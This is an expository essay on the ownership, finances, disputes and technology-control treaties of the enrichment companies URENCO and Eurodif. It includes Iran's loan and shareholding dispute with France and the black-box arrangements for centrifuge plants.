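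URENCO's chief executive attributed the company's steady profits to its technology rather than to government grants from many years before, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. He did not dispute that URENCO had received the grants. The magazine later reported that, at one stage of a long dispute, a US trade court had sided with URENCO and Eurodif because the duty laws did not cover sales of enrichment services. The ruling did not settle whether the states had subsidised the companies.

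The 2.26% figure is a poor measure of the subsidies in the 1970s. This kind of duty offsets only the benefit that subsidies still give to the imports under investigation, so it can be low even if the original support was large.

It is also unclear how long URENCO took to cover its costs, because neither Scheinman nor the IAEA group gives a year. In 1981 Scheinman still cited URENCO as a venture that its partners might continue despite economic uncertainty because they believed in its long-term logic. By the time of the American case, URENCO's chief executive could point to consistent profits. Covering its costs therefore probably took at least ten years, and may have taken much longer.

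### One company again

While URENCO operated as three national companies, each could design and make centrifuges and build and run its own plant. This gave every partner a complete industry, but URENCO was paying for many of the same skills three times, an expense the founders had joined forces to avoid.

The 1993 restructuring ended this duplication and put the business under one headquarters in Britain. The IAEA group reports that the plants also returned to single ownership, but does not say when. Urenco Deutschland runs the German plant at Gronau. According to its annual management report, *Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2025*, its only shareholder is another URENCO company in London. The German utilities therefore have no larger stake in Gronau than in the Dutch plant at Almelo.

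In effect the partners went back to equal thirds, but they no longer had to negotiate a contribution to each plant. URENCO can use profits from one country to build in another, and it can borrow against the whole business. But URENCO's *Annual report and accounts 2025* explains that the company cannot issue new shares unless all its shareholders agree. If one refuses, URENCO has to pay for expansion from earnings, debt or outside support.

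### Building as orders arrive

A centrifuge plant is expensive to build, so before construction starts, its owner needs some assurance that customers will pay for the output for many years. Most enrichment customers buy under long-term contracts, which provide that assurance and help the owner borrow.

In New Mexico, URENCO is adding 700,000 SWU a year of capacity in eight steps, each a new cascade that provides about 87,500 SWU a year, or 60% of what one large reactor uses. The first cascade began production in May 2025, and World Nuclear News' *Milestone for Urenco USA expansion project* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the sixth had started. The early cascades could produce uranium for sale while workers installed the rest. A leading fab costs much more, so its owners could not start this small.

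Sales outside the founding countries made URENCO much larger than its home market required. In 2005 its three European plants had a combined capacity of 6 million SWU a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) put the total at 16.9 million at the end of 2012, after the American plant had opened. Capacity was about 17.9 million in 2022 and 17.2 million at the end of 2025. The 2025 capacity is enough to supply nearly 120 large reactors, far more than Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have. URENCO serves more than 50 customers in over 20 countries, and its largest contract to date is with the French utility EDF.

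Contracts and building in stages did not remove the risk of building too much. URENCO invested about $5 billion in its New Mexico plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco to build new US enrichment plant capacity*, and began production there in 2010. Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2018* records that the company wrote down the value of its American operations by €760 million in 2016. The write-down turned what would have been a profit of €283.8 million into a loss of €456.3 million. In 2020, *URENCO 1970‒2020*, by the campaign group Laka, still described large overcapacity in the enrichment market and a shrinking order book. A company that builds in stages can stop adding cascades when demand weakens, but it has already paid for the ones it has installed.

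Long-term contracts also delay the benefit of rising prices. The spot price, which buyers pay for prompt delivery, was between $90 and $110 per SWU in early 2005 and about $200 at the end of 2025. URENCO was still delivering under old contracts at lower prices, and it expected its margins to improve as those contracts ended.

### The latest accounts

Urenco's *Interim Financial Statements* (2026) covers the six months to June 2026. Together with the last annual report, it gives these figures:

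| | Year 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €2,096.2 million | €645.4 million |
| Net income | €248.5 million | €12.9 million |
| Borrowings at end of period | €1,100.7 million | €1,100.3 million |
| Net cash at end of period, as URENCO reports it | €844.5 million | €636.8 million |
| Order book at end of period | €21.3 billion | €27.3 billion |

Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 22% lower than a year earlier, mainly because URENCO had scheduled more deliveries for the second half. The order book is a better measure of demand. It extends into the 2040s and equals about thirteen years of revenue at the 2025 rate.

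In 2025 URENCO's operations brought in €918.7 million after tax. That covered its capital spending of €615.8 million and left about €303 million, slightly more than the €300 million it paid in dividends. It also raised nearly €500 million by selling bonds. The owners were thus taking money out while customers and lenders financed the company's expansion, the reverse of the arrangement in the 1970s.

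The reported net cash makes URENCO look richer than it is. In June 2026, the figure included €723.2 million of investments that the company had set aside for future nuclear costs at its American and Dutch plants. Without them, URENCO had net debt of about €86 million. The net cash figure also leaves out provisions of €4.2 billion, nearly four times the company's borrowings, for future costs such as dismantling plants and disposing of depleted uranium.

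### The current expansion

URENCO plans to add 4.6 million SWU of annual capacity by 2036, equal to 27% of its total at the end of 2025. The table combines the company's plans with an estimate for Gronau from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026).

| Site | New annual capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, existing building | 700,000 SWU | 2025 to 2027 |
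| Almelo, two stages | 1.5 million SWU | Second stage from 2030 |
| Gronau | About 300,000 SWU | First centrifuges in place by mid-2026 |
| New Mexico, new plant | 2.1 million SWU | 2032 to 2036 |

URENCO's total capacity will not rise by the full amount it adds unless it also maintains its older machines. Capacity fell slightly during 2025 even though three new cascades started in New Mexico. The company is refurbishing cascades at all four sites.

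The new American plant will cost several billion dollars. URENCO had applied for US government money to expand domestic fuel production, but the government awarded $2.7 billion to three other companies. URENCO responded that it would add capacity in the United States if long-term contracts supported the investment. It announced the plant in June 2026, after its order book had grown by more than a quarter in six months.

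URENCO has state support at Capenhurst, its British site, where it is building a plant for fuel enriched to up to 20%, which some new reactor designs need. The British government is contributing £196 million and URENCO is matching that sum, according to the company's results announcement (Urenco, 2025). Few of the reactors that would use this fuel exist yet, so the company cannot rely on the established customers who support its other expansions. It signed its first binding commercial contract for the fuel in 2025 and expects to begin production in the early 2030s.

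## How Eurodif tied ownership to output

Each member of Eurodif paid for a share of one large plant in France and had to buy the same share of its output. A country with a quarter of the shares had to take and pay for a quarter of the enrichment, even if it had no use for it. The arrangement suited members whose reactors came into service on time and who stayed on good terms with France, but Italy's reactors were late. Iran gave up its nuclear programme after the 1979 revolution and spent the next twelve years in dispute with France over the money.

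### A French company with foreign owners

The founders set up Eurodif on 27 November 1973 as a *société anonyme*, an ordinary French share company. URENCO's governments had signed a treaty before they had a company, but Eurodif existed for more than six years without a treaty. The French government told the National Assembly in 1973 that it guaranteed the completion of the plant. France, Belgium and Spain signed a convention only in March 1980, when the plant was already making deliveries. Genton says the convention covered taxes, safeguards and the peaceful use of the uranium, and he describes nothing in it like URENCO's Joint Committee.

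The French kept control of management and operations, according to Scheinman. The partners shared the non-sensitive technology, supplied some of the ordinary equipment and received the information they needed for decisions that all shareholders made together.

The members found it very hard to agree on a site, and the Italians resented the eventual choice of Tricastin, in France. Genton reports that the Belgian and Italian sites were at least as good economically and technically, and that Italy offered better tax terms. Tricastin won because the French Atomic Energy Commission, which was promoting the project and owned the process, fully backed it.

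France gained a great deal from hosting the plant. French firms received three-quarters of the orders for the 15-billion-franc project, although France's stake was only about half. The plant employed around 900 people permanently, and Genton expected it to earn France a net 70 billion francs in foreign currency over its first fifteen years of full production.

In return, the convention exempted Eurodif's profits from French corporation tax in proportion to the foreign public stake. France also refunded the tax on its own public stake. Without the exemption, France would have taxed its partners' profits from a plant they had helped pay for. These terms applied retroactively from the company's founding, and Genton complained that parliament could only approve what had already been done.

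### Who owned how much

At full capacity the plant could supply 10.8 million SWU a year, so each 1% of the capital entitled a member to 108,000 SWU a year. One of France's standard 900-megawatt reactors used a little over 100,000 SWU a year, according to CPDP's *Le contexte*, a briefing for France's 2004 public debate on replacing the plant. A member's percentage stake was therefore close to the number of such reactors it could fuel.

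The shares changed several times. The 1977 figures come from an American survey that Barzashka quotes in *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, the 1980 figures from Genton, and the 1999 figures from a US trade investigation reported in the Federal Register.

| Share of Eurodif's capital | 1977 | 1980 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, held directly | 28% | 36.53% | 44.65% |
| Sofidif (60% French, 40% Iranian) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
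| Italy | 25% | 16.25% | About 8% (inferred) |
| Spain | 11% | 11.11% | About 11% (inferred) |
| Belgium | 11% | 11.11% | About 11% (inferred) |
| **French total, with its part of Sofidif** | 43% | 51.53% | 59.65% |
| **Iranian total, through Sofidif** | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The inferred figures assume that Spain and Belgium kept their holdings. France probably bought out one of the two Italian public bodies that held 8.125% each in 1980. By 1999 its direct holding had grown by almost exactly that amount, and only one Italian body remained among the major shareholders listed in the Federal Register.

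Iran held its stake through Sofidif, a company that the French and Iranian atomic energy agencies owned together. Sofidif owned 25% of Eurodif and Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, so Iran indirectly owned 10% of Eurodif, which corresponded to about 1.08 million SWU a year.

Iran owned its 10% of the capital through Sofidif, which was the shareholder, so Iran did not have 10% of the votes. As Sofidif's majority owner, France could presumably decide how Sofidif voted unless the two countries had agreed otherwise. If France did decide, it controlled 53% of the votes in 1977, its own 28% plus Sofidif's 25%. Scheinman instead dates French majority control to 1980, when France's economic interest first exceeded 50%.

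Scheinman and the IAEA group put Italy's original share at 23%, but 25% is the better figure for its share just before the cut. In Scheinman's account, Italy dropped from 23% to 16% while Cogema, the French state's nuclear fuel company, rose from 42% to 51%. Italy would then have given up seven points and Cogema gained nine, and no other seller accounts for the difference. In Genton's figures, Italy dropped from 25% to 16.25%, a loss of 8.75 points. Subtracting those points from Cogema's final 51.53% leaves 42.78%, which matches both Scheinman's starting figure for Cogema and the 1977 survey. Italy may still have held 23% at some earlier date.

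### Italy's unwanted quarter

Eurodif's take-or-pay contracts required each member to pay for its agreed quantity whether or not it took delivery. The plant therefore had guaranteed buyers before it had produced anything. Each member also bore the risk that its forecast of how many reactors it would have ten years later was wrong.

Italy badly overestimated how much enrichment it would need. Its 25% share came to 2.7 million SWU a year, enough for about 27 reactors of the French type, but its nuclear programme fell far behind schedule. Some Italian politicians wanted to leave Eurodif, according to Scheinman, but most preferred to negotiate a smaller share. Italy had little to bargain with, but it refused to sign the 1980 convention until the negotiations had succeeded. Genton thought Italy was also protesting against a payment of 50 million francs to the communities around Tricastin, because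 Eurodif's members had not originally agreed to the payment.

In the summer of 1980 Cogema agreed in principle to buy part of the Italian holding, and the Italian government then decided to join the convention. Italy's share fell to 16.25%, which reduced the output it had to pay for by about 945,000 SWU a year, to around 1.75 million. Scheinman writes that Cogema took more than half of Italy's interest, but by his own percentages it took less than a third, and by Genton's about 35%.

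Italy escaped part of its obligation only because France was building reactors quickly and could take over the enrichment. If all the members had cut their programmes at the same time, none would have had a reason to buy another's share, and the contracts would have held each of them to its original share. URENCO's members had dealt with similar disagreements about timing by making the host country pay more for each plant. Eurodif had only one plant, so its members had to transfer shares instead, and each transfer increased France's stake. All of the growth in the French share between 1977 and 1980, and probably all of it afterwards, came from Italy. The IAEA group attributes the growth to both Italy and Iran, but Iran's share stayed at 10%.

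Take-or-pay also affected what EDF, France's then state-owned electricity company, paid. EDF signed its first contract with Eurodif in 1975. The US Department of Commerce found that, in 1999, EDF paid Eurodif higher prices than customers outside the shareholder group did. According to the Federal Register, the American companies and unions behind the complaint alleged that France had set the price to cover the plant's depreciation and give Eurodif a steady income. *Issues and Decision Memorandum* (Claeys 2006), a later decision in the same case, found that in 2004 EDF paid Eurodif more per SWU than it paid its other suppliers.

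The premium seems to have shrunk. The Department of Commerce valued it at 13.62% of the relevant sales in its preliminary finding for 1999 and at 1.53% for 2004, though it used different comparison prices in the two years. The department's *Low Enriched Uranium from France* (2007) records that Commerce revoked the duties after the court rulings on enrichment services.

The 1999 comparison left out the other shareholders, so none of this shows what Belgium, Spain or Italy paid. The evidence is still consistent with Eurodif's design, because buyers with long-term commitments, unlike outside customers, could not go elsewhere if Eurodif charged too much.

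### Iran's loan, shares and fuel contract

Iran had three separate connections to Eurodif: it lent money to the French Atomic Energy Commission, owned part of Sofidif, and had a contract to buy enrichment. Accounts of the dispute often conflate them.

The loan was for $1 billion. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* dates it to 1974, while *Franco-Iranian Loan Negotiations Pick Up*, in the Middle Eastern oil newsletter MEES, dates it to 1975. The French Court of Cassation's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989) explains the difference. The two governments concluded a general agreement on scientific and industrial co-operation in 1974 and signed the loan agreements under it on 23 February 1975. The French state guaranteed repayment.

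According to the Court of Cassation, the agreement that brought Iran into Eurodif through Sofidif gave it a right to enriched uranium in proportion to its capital. Arms Control Today instead writes that Iran's loan to France entitled it to buy 10% of the plant's output. France probably would not have offered the shares without the loan, but the distinction mattered later, when France repaid the loan and still refused to supply uranium.

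In 1975 Iran joined Coredif, a consortium formed to study demand and, if the study justified it, build a second plant of the same kind. By the figures Barzashka quotes, Iran held 20% of Coredif directly and Eurodif held 51%. Iran's tenth of Eurodif's holding brought its total interest to about 25%. The second plant was never built. In 1977 Iran paid Eurodif another $180 million for future enrichment.

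#### Repudiation

The new Iranian government did not want the nuclear programme it had inherited. In early 1979 Iran stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it needed and suspended its payments, both as a customer and as a shareholder. In June it formally told Eurodif's board that it would not meet its commercial commitments. According to Genton, it made contradictory statements about whether it would keep its stake in Sofidif.

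Eurodif had not missed any deliveries to Iran when Iran cancelled. Under the schedule Genton gives, Iran was to send its first natural uranium in June 1980 and receive its first enriched uranium in January 1981, nineteen months after it cancelled.

Eurodif and Sofidif began arbitration at the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris. Eurodif put its loss at nearly nine billion francs from 1981 to 1990, about twice the value of the loan at the exchange rate of the time. To make sure they could collect, the two companies also asked a French court to freeze the money that the Atomic Energy Commission owed Iran.

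#### The freezing of the debt

Foreign courts normally cannot seize a state's property, so the French courts had to decide whether the loan repayments counted as Iran's public money or as part of a commercial deal. They took ten years and changed their answer during that time.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Commercial Court, Paris | Froze the debt |
| 21 April 1982 | Court of Appeal, Paris | Lifted the freeze, because the money would become ordinary public funds once it was back in Iran |
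| 14 March 1984 | Court of Cassation | Overturned that ruling, because a state can lose immunity for assets it has committed to the commercial activity behind the claim |
| 9 July 1986 | Court of Appeal, Versailles | Kept the freeze, after finding that Iran had committed the money to such an activity |
| 20 March 1989 | Court of Cassation | Rejected Iran's appeals |

In the last of these cases, Iran argued that the freeze interfered with the arbitration and that the loan contract did not tie the money to Eurodif. The Court of Cassation held that a court could freeze assets if a debt appeared to exist, without deciding the dispute, and could look at the other agreements to determine the loan's purpose. The rulings settled only whether the money could stay frozen, and how much Iran owed was for the arbitrators to decide.

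Iran was in a weak position because France had so many roles in the dispute. A French state agency owed Iran the money, and the French state guaranteed the debt. A French state company controlled the two firms that were claiming against Iran, and French courts decided whether those firms could hold on to the repayments. The courts ruled for Iran once, in 1982, so they were not simply following the government. But a partner in Iran's position had good reason to want its money held outside France, or at least controlled by a court outside France.

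#### Repayment and settlement

France and Iran began to settle the dispute directly while the court cases continued. Late in 1986, a few months after the Versailles court upheld the freeze, France repaid $330 million of the loan. In May 1987 the Iranian parliament ratified an agreement to send the loan dispute to international arbitration, as MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* reported. By December the loan was part of a wider negotiation. The French foreign ministry hinted at a second instalment soon after the two countries had apparently agreed to let each other's embassy staff go home, according to MEES's *France Hints at Second Repayment of Eurodif Loan* (1987).

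A final settlement seemed close in July 1991, when the Iranian foreign minister came to Paris to sign it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* relays French newspaper reports that he then asked for enriched uranium as part of the deal. France refused because Iran had no working nuclear power station and so no obvious civilian use for the material. France had also just announced that it would sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made the request more awkward.

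The two sides settled at the end of 1991, with no uranium for Iran. Iran received $1.6 billion in total for the loan and interest, according to Arms Control Today, and French firms were compensated for their losses, partly by an export insurance company. If Iran had paid out the whole loan in 1975 and the total includes the 1986 instalment, the $600 million in interest amounts to simple interest of about 4% a year. American inflation was higher than that over the period, so in real terms Iran got back less than it had lent. The IAEA group writes that Iran recovered most of its initial investment, which fits the loan but not the shares, because Iran kept its stake in Sofidif.

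#### Why Iran received no uranium

Iran received nothing from Eurodif, at first because it had cancelled its orders and, after about 1990, because France refused to supply it. Each side has tended to stress the period that supports its case.

Iran had a reasonable claim to enriched uranium from Eurodif in 1991. It was still a shareholder, and its entry agreement had linked its share of the capital to a share of the output. France replied that the supply contract had expired in 1990. On that view, the shares had given Iran a right to buy under a contract, and were only a financial investment once the contract ended. There were also practical arguments for refusing, since Iran had no reactor to put the fuel in, was under Western sanctions and had itself abandoned the contract. No arbitrator's ruling on whether the shares alone gave Iran a right to output is on record, and the settlement left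 that question open.

France made its position explicit in April 2007, when its foreign ministry said that under the 1991 agreement Iran could draw income from its stake but had no right to take enriched uranium or access nuclear technology. By then UN sanctions had frozen the assets of Iran's atomic energy organisation, so it could not collect the income either.

### An obsolete plant and a replacement the partners could not assess

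Diffusion was a sensible choice in 1973, when centrifuges had not yet been proven on an industrial scale. But by the 2000s Eurodif was competing with centrifuge plants, and its heavy use of electricity had become a serious disadvantage.

The IAEA group tried to estimate what this cost. It assumed that a diffusion plant needs 3,000 megawatts to produce 10 million SWU a year and pays 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, and it concluded that the electricity in each SWU might cost close to $60. Its own inputs give a higher figure:

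3,000 MW × 8,760 hours = 26.28 billion kWh a year

26.28 billion kWh ÷ 10 million SWU = 2,628 kWh per SWU

2,628 kWh × $0.03 = about $79 per SWU

The group does not explain the gap. It may have assumed cheaper electricity, since a price of 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour would give $60 per SWU. Or it may have assumed that the plant drew its full 3,000 megawatts only three-quarters of the time, but then each SWU would have taken 2,000 kilowatt-hours, well below the 2,500 in CPDP's briefing. At 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, 2,500 kilowatt-hours cost $75, so a figure between $75 and $79 is more plausible than $60 at that price.

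The correction matters because Eurodif's margin was thin. At the early-2005 spot price of $90 to $110 per SWU, electricity at $60 would have left Eurodif $30 to $50 for everything else, and electricity at $79 only $11 to $31. In the late 1980s, spot prices had been as low as $60 to $80, and electricity at 3 cents a kilowatt-hour would have used up almost all of that. On the highest estimate of its consumption, a centrifuge plant paid about $4.50 per SWU for electricity. At Eurodif's output of roughly eight million SWU a year, the difference between $79 and $4.50 came to nearly $600 million annually.

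These calculations overstate Eurodif's disadvantage. It sold much of its output under long-term contracts rather than at spot prices, and EDF supplied its own electricity for the enrichment it bought. The plant was also old and mostly paid for, while a new centrifuge plant would need a large investment. These factors help explain why Eurodif could keep operating for so long despite its disadvantage, although no company would have built another plant like it.

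By 2004 the plant's operator, Areva, the successor to Cogema, had decided to replace it with centrifuges. French engineers had spent years trying to separate uranium-235 with lasers. The method worked in principle but would have cost far too much, according to CPDP, and the United States gave up a similar project in 1999. France had dropped its own centrifuge research at the end of the 1970s, a decision that former employees and trade unions criticised during the public debate. Areva therefore had to buy into URENCO's centrifuge company.

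Eurodif's other shareholders relied on French judgement throughout. The IAEA group notes that they could take part in a broad decision to change technology but could not see the detailed technical assessment of its risks, which the host kept confidential, so they would have to invest in a new plant without reading it. The group thought that partners with a lot of money at stake might find this unacceptable, and considered URENCO's arrangement clearly better in this respect. Scheinman had written in 1981 that the partners received the information they needed for joint decisions. The two accounts can both be right, because in 1981 the shareholders were running a plant with a proven process, and by 2005 they needed to judge a new process.

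The European partners stayed out of the new plant. According to CPDP's *Compte-rendu du débat public*, the official report on the debate, members of the public asked why Italy, Spain and Belgium were not involved. Areva answered that Eurodif's European minority shareholders knew about the project and had not wanted to join. Their lack of access to the technical assessment may have put them off, but they had other reasons. Italy had closed its nuclear power stations, Belgium had passed a law to phase out its own, and enrichment was easy to buy, so neither country needed to own a plant.

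Eurodif stopped enriching uranium on 7 June 2012, after 33 years. The Fukushima accident of March 2011 had brought the closure forward by cutting demand from Japan, one of Eurodif's main foreign markets. In 2004 Areva had expected to finish dismantling the plant around 2020, but by 2017 the plan was for thirty years of work.

### What security of supply meant

The IAEA group wrote that Eurodif gave its European partners "irrevocable security of supply". Neither the group nor Scheinman reports any case in which France withheld uranium from Belgium, Spain or Italy. For more than thirty years, Eurodif provided that security to countries that kept up their payments and had reactors to fuel, and gave them a source of enrichment outside the United States and the Soviet Union.

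"Irrevocable" is still too strong a word for France's commitment, because no serious quarrel with these three partners ever tested it. For much of the period, the partners could also have bought enrichment elsewhere. Around 2004, world capacity was about 50 million SWU a year and demand was about 38 million. The shortage that the members had paid to protect themselves against mostly did not come, and Italy's main difficulty was too much supply.

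The French thought a plant at home was better than a share in one abroad. Genton told parliament that one benefit of the Tricastin site was that it spared France the political risks of having such an important part of its fuel supply abroad. The partners had to accept those risks when they accepted the site. They could trust France more easily because they were its neighbours and, for most of the plant's life, fellow members of the European Community.

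Iran had no such relationship to fall back on after 1979. It had broken its contract, and a commercial supplier might also have refused to revive the old terms in 1991. But France also did not want to send enriched uranium to a country with no reactor and uncertain intentions, and it could refuse without any other member's consent because the plant was on French soil and under French management. The IAEA group rated Eurodif highly as a model for non-proliferation because the host could stop a delivery it considered dangerous, and a member that disagreed could do little except go to court or negotiate.

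The refusal also hurt non-proliferation efforts. In the mid-2000s Russia proposed that Iran give up enrichment at home and take a share in a joint plant on Russian soil, an arrangement much like Eurodif. Arms Control Today reported that Iranian officials cited their experience in France as proof that foreign suppliers were unreliable, and used it to argue that Iran should enrich its own uranium.

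## How each venture controlled access to its technology

URENCO's founders pooled their technology, while France kept Eurodif's to itself. In the 1990s URENCO's three governments added a "black box" arrangement for plants abroad, under which a plant's owner or host can run the centrifuges but may not learn how to make them. The governments created it for the United States, not to keep secrets from one another, and later extended it to France.

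The IAEA expert group distinguished four levels of access that a joint venture can give its members: full access, know-how for assembling and maintaining the equipment, know-how for operating it, and no access. The arrangements compare roughly as follows on that scale.

| Arrangement | Who can learn to make the equipment | Access for the other participants |
|---|---|---|
| URENCO among its founders, from 1970 | All three members | No other participants |
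| Eurodif | France | None to the barriers |
| Black-box plants in the United States and France | ETC, which makes the centrifuges | Operation, with a few exceptions |

### Pooling and sole possession

According to Scheinman, URENCO's partners kept equal access to one another's work even after they went back to separate centrifuge designs in 1974, so each partner could see what the others had developed and still build something different. Under the division of labour after 1993, designers, manufacturers and researchers in different countries depended on this exchange to do their jobs.

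Pooling technology also meant that one careless partner could lose everyone's secrets, as the Netherlands did when designs leaked to Pakistan. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, URENCO's three partner countries have had a common data protection system since at least the mid-1990s, supported by their counterintelligence and police services.

Eurodif's secret was the porous barrier that separated the uranium isotopes. The compressors and heat exchangers in a diffusion plant are closer to ordinary industrial machinery, so France could share them without revealing the barrier technology.

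### How URENCO's technology moved into ETC

Areva, now Orano, concluded that a joint venture with URENCO would be the cheapest, quickest and least risky way to replace Eurodif's plant. The European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.3099* (2004), the merger decision that allowed the deal, also gives URENCO's reasons. Selling half of ETC would earn URENCO a return on decades of research and bring ETC a large new customer. Areva planned a plant of 7.5 million SWU a year, bigger than URENCO's three European plants combined.

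Before the sale, URENCO moved its centrifuge factories, technology, staff and the necessary money into ETC. Areva acquired its half in 2006.

The transfer to ETC may explain why people think URENCO closed its technology to its own founders. In *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a study for an international disarmament commission, Glaser (2009) points out that even URENCO's plants in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have been black boxes in many respects since ETC was formed in 2003. Hibbs and Rengifo agree that, in principle, neither URENCO nor Areva has access to the technology inside the centrifuges it runs.

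But this barrier separates an operating company from its supplier, and it was set up more than thirty years after the founders began pooling their work. The three founding countries kept the knowledge because the engineers and factories that had it moved into ETC.

The treaty that governs ETC allows French citizens to see classified information if they have security clearance and need it for their work. Glaser also writes that only the URENCO countries have access to ETC's technology, which may describe the practice at the time but is not a treaty rule.

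### The Treaty of Cardiff

Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and France signed the Treaty of Cardiff on 12 July 2005, and it came into force a year later. The text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). The four governments supervise ETC through a Quadripartite Committee, which must act unanimously, like URENCO's Joint Committee. It decides on secrecy rules, transfers of centrifuge technology to other countries, changes in the control of ETC and the sites of its factories. It has no power over exports of enriched uranium, so the treaty gives URENCO's governments no vote on whom France supplies from its own plant.

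#### What owners may not know

Under Article VII(2), the governments must ensure that owning ETC shares, directly or through another company, does not give any present or future shareholder access to classified information. The rule applies to both URENCO and Areva. It also covers the British and Dutch governments as owners of URENCO, although they can still receive information as supervisors of ETC.

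The treaty defines classified information to include information embodied in centrifuge equipment and components. A finished centrifuge therefore has the same legal protection as a secret drawing, and a plant owner who opened one without permission would gain access to classified information.

Anyone who sees information graded confidential or above must have clearance from their national security agency and a need to know it. Citizens of other countries cannot see it unless the Quadripartite Committee agrees. The agencies register documents in the two highest grades separately and check every year that none is missing.

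#### What customers get in return

A company that cannot copy or repair its main equipment depends heavily on the supplier. Three provisions of Article II make this dependence easier to accept:

- **Supply.** Under paragraph 6, nothing in the treaty may hinder the right of URENCO and Areva to obtain centrifuges from ETC. Each company certifies for itself how many it needs.
- **Equal treatment.** Under paragraph 7, the governments must ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries, subject to the rest of the treaty. Without this rule, Areva might have feared that ETC would keep its best machines for URENCO.
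- **Improvements.** Under paragraph 10, the governments must help, where necessary, to pass on to ETC any centrifuge technology that arises in plants using its machines. An improvement that engineers discover at a French plant can thus reach URENCO's plants through ETC.

The treaty also makes it hard for a customer to turn its operating experience into a rival centrifuge. It extends Almelo's rule on outside research to the parent companies, so both they and the governments must first offer ETC any commercial centrifuge programme and, later, its results.

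#### Reporting a breach

If classified information is lost, or an agency reasonably suspects that an unauthorised person has seen it, the national agency concerned must promptly tell the Quadripartite Committee and the other three agencies. It must then investigate and report its findings, including what it has done to prevent a repetition.

Only the country where a security breach took place can decide whether it was a crime and prosecute it. The other partner countries can submit evidence and have a right to learn the outcome. A government with lax security therefore investigates its own breaches, but it may not hide them from its partners.

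The treaty runs for thirty years, so no country can withdraw on its own before 2036. A country that withdraws must still follow the secrecy rules, as under the Treaty of Almelo.

### One supplier for two competitors

URENCO and Areva sold enrichment to the same power companies. Together they had held about 80% of the European market for thirteen years and had about 40% of the world market. France, Germany and Sweden asked the European Commission to examine whether sharing ETC would end competition between the two companies.

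The Commission was concerned that either parent could block the other's expansion. Under the original agreement, ETC's board had to approve every sale of centrifuges unanimously, and each parent appointed half of the board. Centrifuge plants run close to full capacity because centrifuges cost little to run compared with what they cost to build, and stopping and restarting them risks damage. A company that could stop its rival from buying more centrifuges could therefore limit how much the rival sold. Both parents would also have learned a good deal about each other's plans.

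URENCO and Areva could easily have coordinated even without an agreement. Only thirteen power companies in the EU ran nuclear plants, and they offered ten to twenty supply opportunities a year. The two suppliers could have divided the customers by not bidding seriously against each other.

The two companies made commitments to resolve these problems, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 6 October 2004 declaring a concentration compatible* (2006), a summary of the ruling, sets them out:

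| Problem | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Each parent could veto the other's centrifuge orders | ETC's executives decide on new orders from the parents, and may refuse one only if it would harm ETC's economic interest |
| ETC could pass information between its parents | Board members may not run either parent's enrichment business, negotiate contracts or see commercially sensitive information that the board does not need |
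| The parents could raise prices together | Both give their contract prices to the Euratom Supply Agency, which can allow more imports if prices rise without good reason |

ETC's auditors report to the Commission on the first two.

The removal of the veto has limits. A new contract cannot be on better terms than ETC's other contracts with the parents, and it still needs any government approval that the treaties require. ETC's board also keeps its vote if an order would require ETC to invest more than a certain sum. The Commission did not publish the exact figure, only that it is less than 20 million. One parent could therefore still have a chance to delay the other's order if it were large enough to require a bigger centrifuge factory. The commitment also does not cover sales to anyone other than the parents, so the board might still vote on supplying a separate British military plant, which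 analysts expect to follow from Britain's 2026 request.

The Treaty of Cardiff bars ETC's parent companies from learning how it makes its centrifuges, and the competition rules bar them from using ETC to learn about each other's business.

### Extending the arrangement to the United States

URENCO's first American agreements predate Areva's stake in ETC. In April 1990 the three governments and the United States agreed on how to protect information exchanged while planning an American plant. The Treaty of Washington followed on 24 July 1992 and allowed the governments to transfer centrifuge technology to a joint venture between URENCO and American companies, for peaceful and non-explosive purposes only. The German law approving the treaty, *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1994), contains its text. The treaty still governs the plant at Eunice, New Mexico, which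 URENCO now owns.

The Treaty of Paris (2011) added France and covers any other American plant that URENCO or Areva builds with ETC's centrifuges. URENCO's planned second plant in New Mexico would come under the treaty unless the governments treat the new plant as part of the Eunice facility. The text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012).

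Neither the Treaty of Cardiff nor the Treaty of Paris contains the term "black box". The Treaty of Paris achieves much the same effect through rules on who may see the information and what they may do with it:

- Classified information normally goes first to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American nuclear regulator, which must protect it at least as strictly as the Europeans do.
- The American government may not use the information for any purpose outside the treaty, commercial or otherwise, without the written consent of the four European governments.
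- Technology that came from one of the URENCO countries may leave the United States only for those three countries, and technology from France may return only to France.
- These duties continue after the treaty ends, for as long as the technology or equipment remains in the United States.

The duty to report losses is one-sided. The NRC must tell the Europeans about any loss in the United States of the information they transferred. The Europeans must report only losses of information that originated in the United States, or of information derived from it, so they would not have to report it if a centrifuge design leaked in Europe.

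#### Data on its way back to Europe

American law created a problem in the other direction. Data generated at an American enrichment plant can count as Restricted Data, a category of nuclear secrets under the Atomic Energy Act, even if European machines produced it. URENCO might therefore have been unable to see how its own centrifuges were performing. Both treaties allow access through a special procedure. Under the Treaty of Paris, it works like this:

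1. The European side writes a guide to the classified data it expects the plant to generate, including the normal and extreme ranges of performance and what failed centrifuges might reveal. It supports the guide with records from its other plants, and the American government has to accept it.
2. Before any such data goes to the Europeans, an American citizen whom the NRC has approved compares it with the guide.
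3. If the data falls outside the guide, the plant withholds it and the American government assesses it. The Europeans may try to show that they already know about the effect, but they do not see the data while doing so.
4. The NRC audits a broad random sample of the data that the plant has sent, usually once a year.

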